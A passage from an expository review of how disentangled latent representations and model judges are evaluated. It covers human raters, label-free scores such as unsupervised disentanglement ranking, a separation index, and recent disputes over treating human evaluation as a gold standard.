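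In this test, people annotated the attributes and removed the image generator's failed edits. Tests that change the model's features instead of the picture also need a judge to decide whether the output changed as intended. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), that judge was a model. To check it, three people reviewed each of 320 pairs of outputs without knowing which output had been steered, and the kappa between the judge and the majority was 0.62.

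Usefulness on a task measures something people want. A fairer classifier is valuable even if nobody can name its latents. People still have to choose the task, including which attribute counts as sensitive. But usefulness can't replace a measure of disentanglement, because an entangled code may work equally well. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable link between disentanglement scores and learning from few examples.

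### Scores that need no labels

A standard that used neither labels nor raters would come closest to removing people from the evaluation. The one from Matthey, Duan and colleagues, called unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled codes are all alike, while each entangled code is entangled in its own way. Researchers train the same kind of model from many random starts and compare the codes in pairs. For each active latent in one model, they calculate

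r² / ΣR

where r is its strongest similarity to any latent in the other model and ΣR is the sum of its similarities to all of them. They do the same in the other direction and average the results.

Suppose one run stores position and size in separate latents, and another run stores them in the opposite order. Each latent has a similarity of 1 to one of the other run's latents and 0 to the other, so the score is 1²/1 = 1. If the second run had rotated the code by 45 degrees, each latent would have a similarity of about 0.71 to both latents of the other run, and the score would be 0.71²/1.41, or about 0.35. But if both runs had rotated the code by the same 45 degrees, they would match perfectly and score 1. The method measures consistency between runs, and uses it as evidence of disentanglement because entangled VAEs are unlikely to match.

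The evidence for UDR on VAEs is fairly good. Across models trained on dSprites and 3D Shapes, its average rank correlation with four scores that use known factors was 0.54, compared with 0.67 among those four scores. In one comparison, the FactorVAE score rated a β-TCVAE and a β-VAE almost equally, at 0.774 and 0.751, while UDR gave them 0.444 and 0.607. The β-VAE's traversals also looked better. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR to choose training settings and found that higher UDR scores typically went with better recovery of known factors.

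UDR has two weaknesses as a final standard. It can't be used to identify a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles the good one. It also often gives higher scores to models that leave out some factors. Human raters might prefer these models too, because their traversals look tidy.

Another label-free score, from Zhu, Xu and Tao's *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability* (2020), measures whether a network can identify from two pictures which latent changed between them. This is easy if one latent moves the heart and the other enlarges it. But with enough examples, a network could also learn to distinguish a latent that moves and enlarges the heart from one that moves and shrinks it, so an entangled code might also score well.

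The separation index in the 2026 VAE framework measures whether different latents affect different parts of the input. It is based on how strongly each latent is linked to each input measurement, and is highest when every measurement is linked to exactly one latent. The links can be estimated from traversals or from a regression, and the choice can change the score a lot. On artificial data with 15 measurements and four factors, the β-VAE scored 0.366 with traversals and 0.906 with regression. The index may also suit tables better than pictures. Moving a heart and enlarging it change many of the same pixels, so a code that separates position from size could still get a low score. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* calls the index a "non-causal proxy".

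None of these scores requires anyone to label pictures, but researchers still decide that consistency, predictability or lack of overlap should count as separation. They then defend that decision by comparing the score with traversals or known factors. Do and Tran make explicit that their label-free measures cover only whether latents are informative and separate, and that their measure of interpretability requires concepts that people have defined.

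### The dispute over the gold standard

Recent criticism of human evaluation comes mainly from research on generated text, where the use of models as judges has made the question urgent. Researchers usually validate a model judge by showing that its ratings correlate with human ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that the human ratings might not be valid either, and that researchers hardly agree on what human judgment is or how to collect it. If people and a model both rate longer answers higher, for example, their ratings will correlate even if neither set of ratings measures quality.

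In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences for 20 details about their human evaluations, such as the number of annotators and the instructions they received. More than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of these details. The most common number of annotators was three, and only about half of the papers with more than one annotator reported how well the annotators agreed. No paper included a calculation, made in advance, of how many examples it needed. The count was lenient, because any mention of a detail earned credit.

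Mei and colleagues nevertheless defend human evaluation. They argue that it should meet a higher standard now that it is increasingly used to check model judges, because errors in the human ratings carry over into whatever relies on them. This answers the complaint about poor reporting well but is weaker against the complaint about validity, because researchers can describe their raters and instructions perfectly and still ask the raters for judgments they can't make.

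*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) argues more directly for human evaluation. It compared human and model ratings of answers from healthcare chatbots. The two model judges agreed with each other but not with the human raters, who penalised missing information, subtle factual errors and language-specific weaknesses that the models tended to overlook. The paper concludes that models can't replace people in such settings. Because rating tens of thousands of answers by hand would cost too much, it suggests that models do most of the ranking while people check the most important or risky decisions.

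The result shows that agreement between models doesn't guarantee accuracy, and neither does agreement between people. The human raters deserve more trust here because many of the errors they caught can be checked against medical facts. Researchers often have no such check on whether a latent is meaningful, unless they turn the question into a prediction about what the latent will do.

When annotators disagree, each of them may be right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes two ways to model human labels. The usual one assumes that each item has a single true label and treats departures from it as error, which more raters can average out. The other gives each annotator their own true label for the item, because people with different knowledge or values can read it in equally defensible ways. It is reasonable to assume a single true label for the size of a heart in dSprites,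 but less reasonable for a latent that makes a face look friendlier to some viewers and more confident to others. More raters would show how common each of those readings is, but not which is correct.
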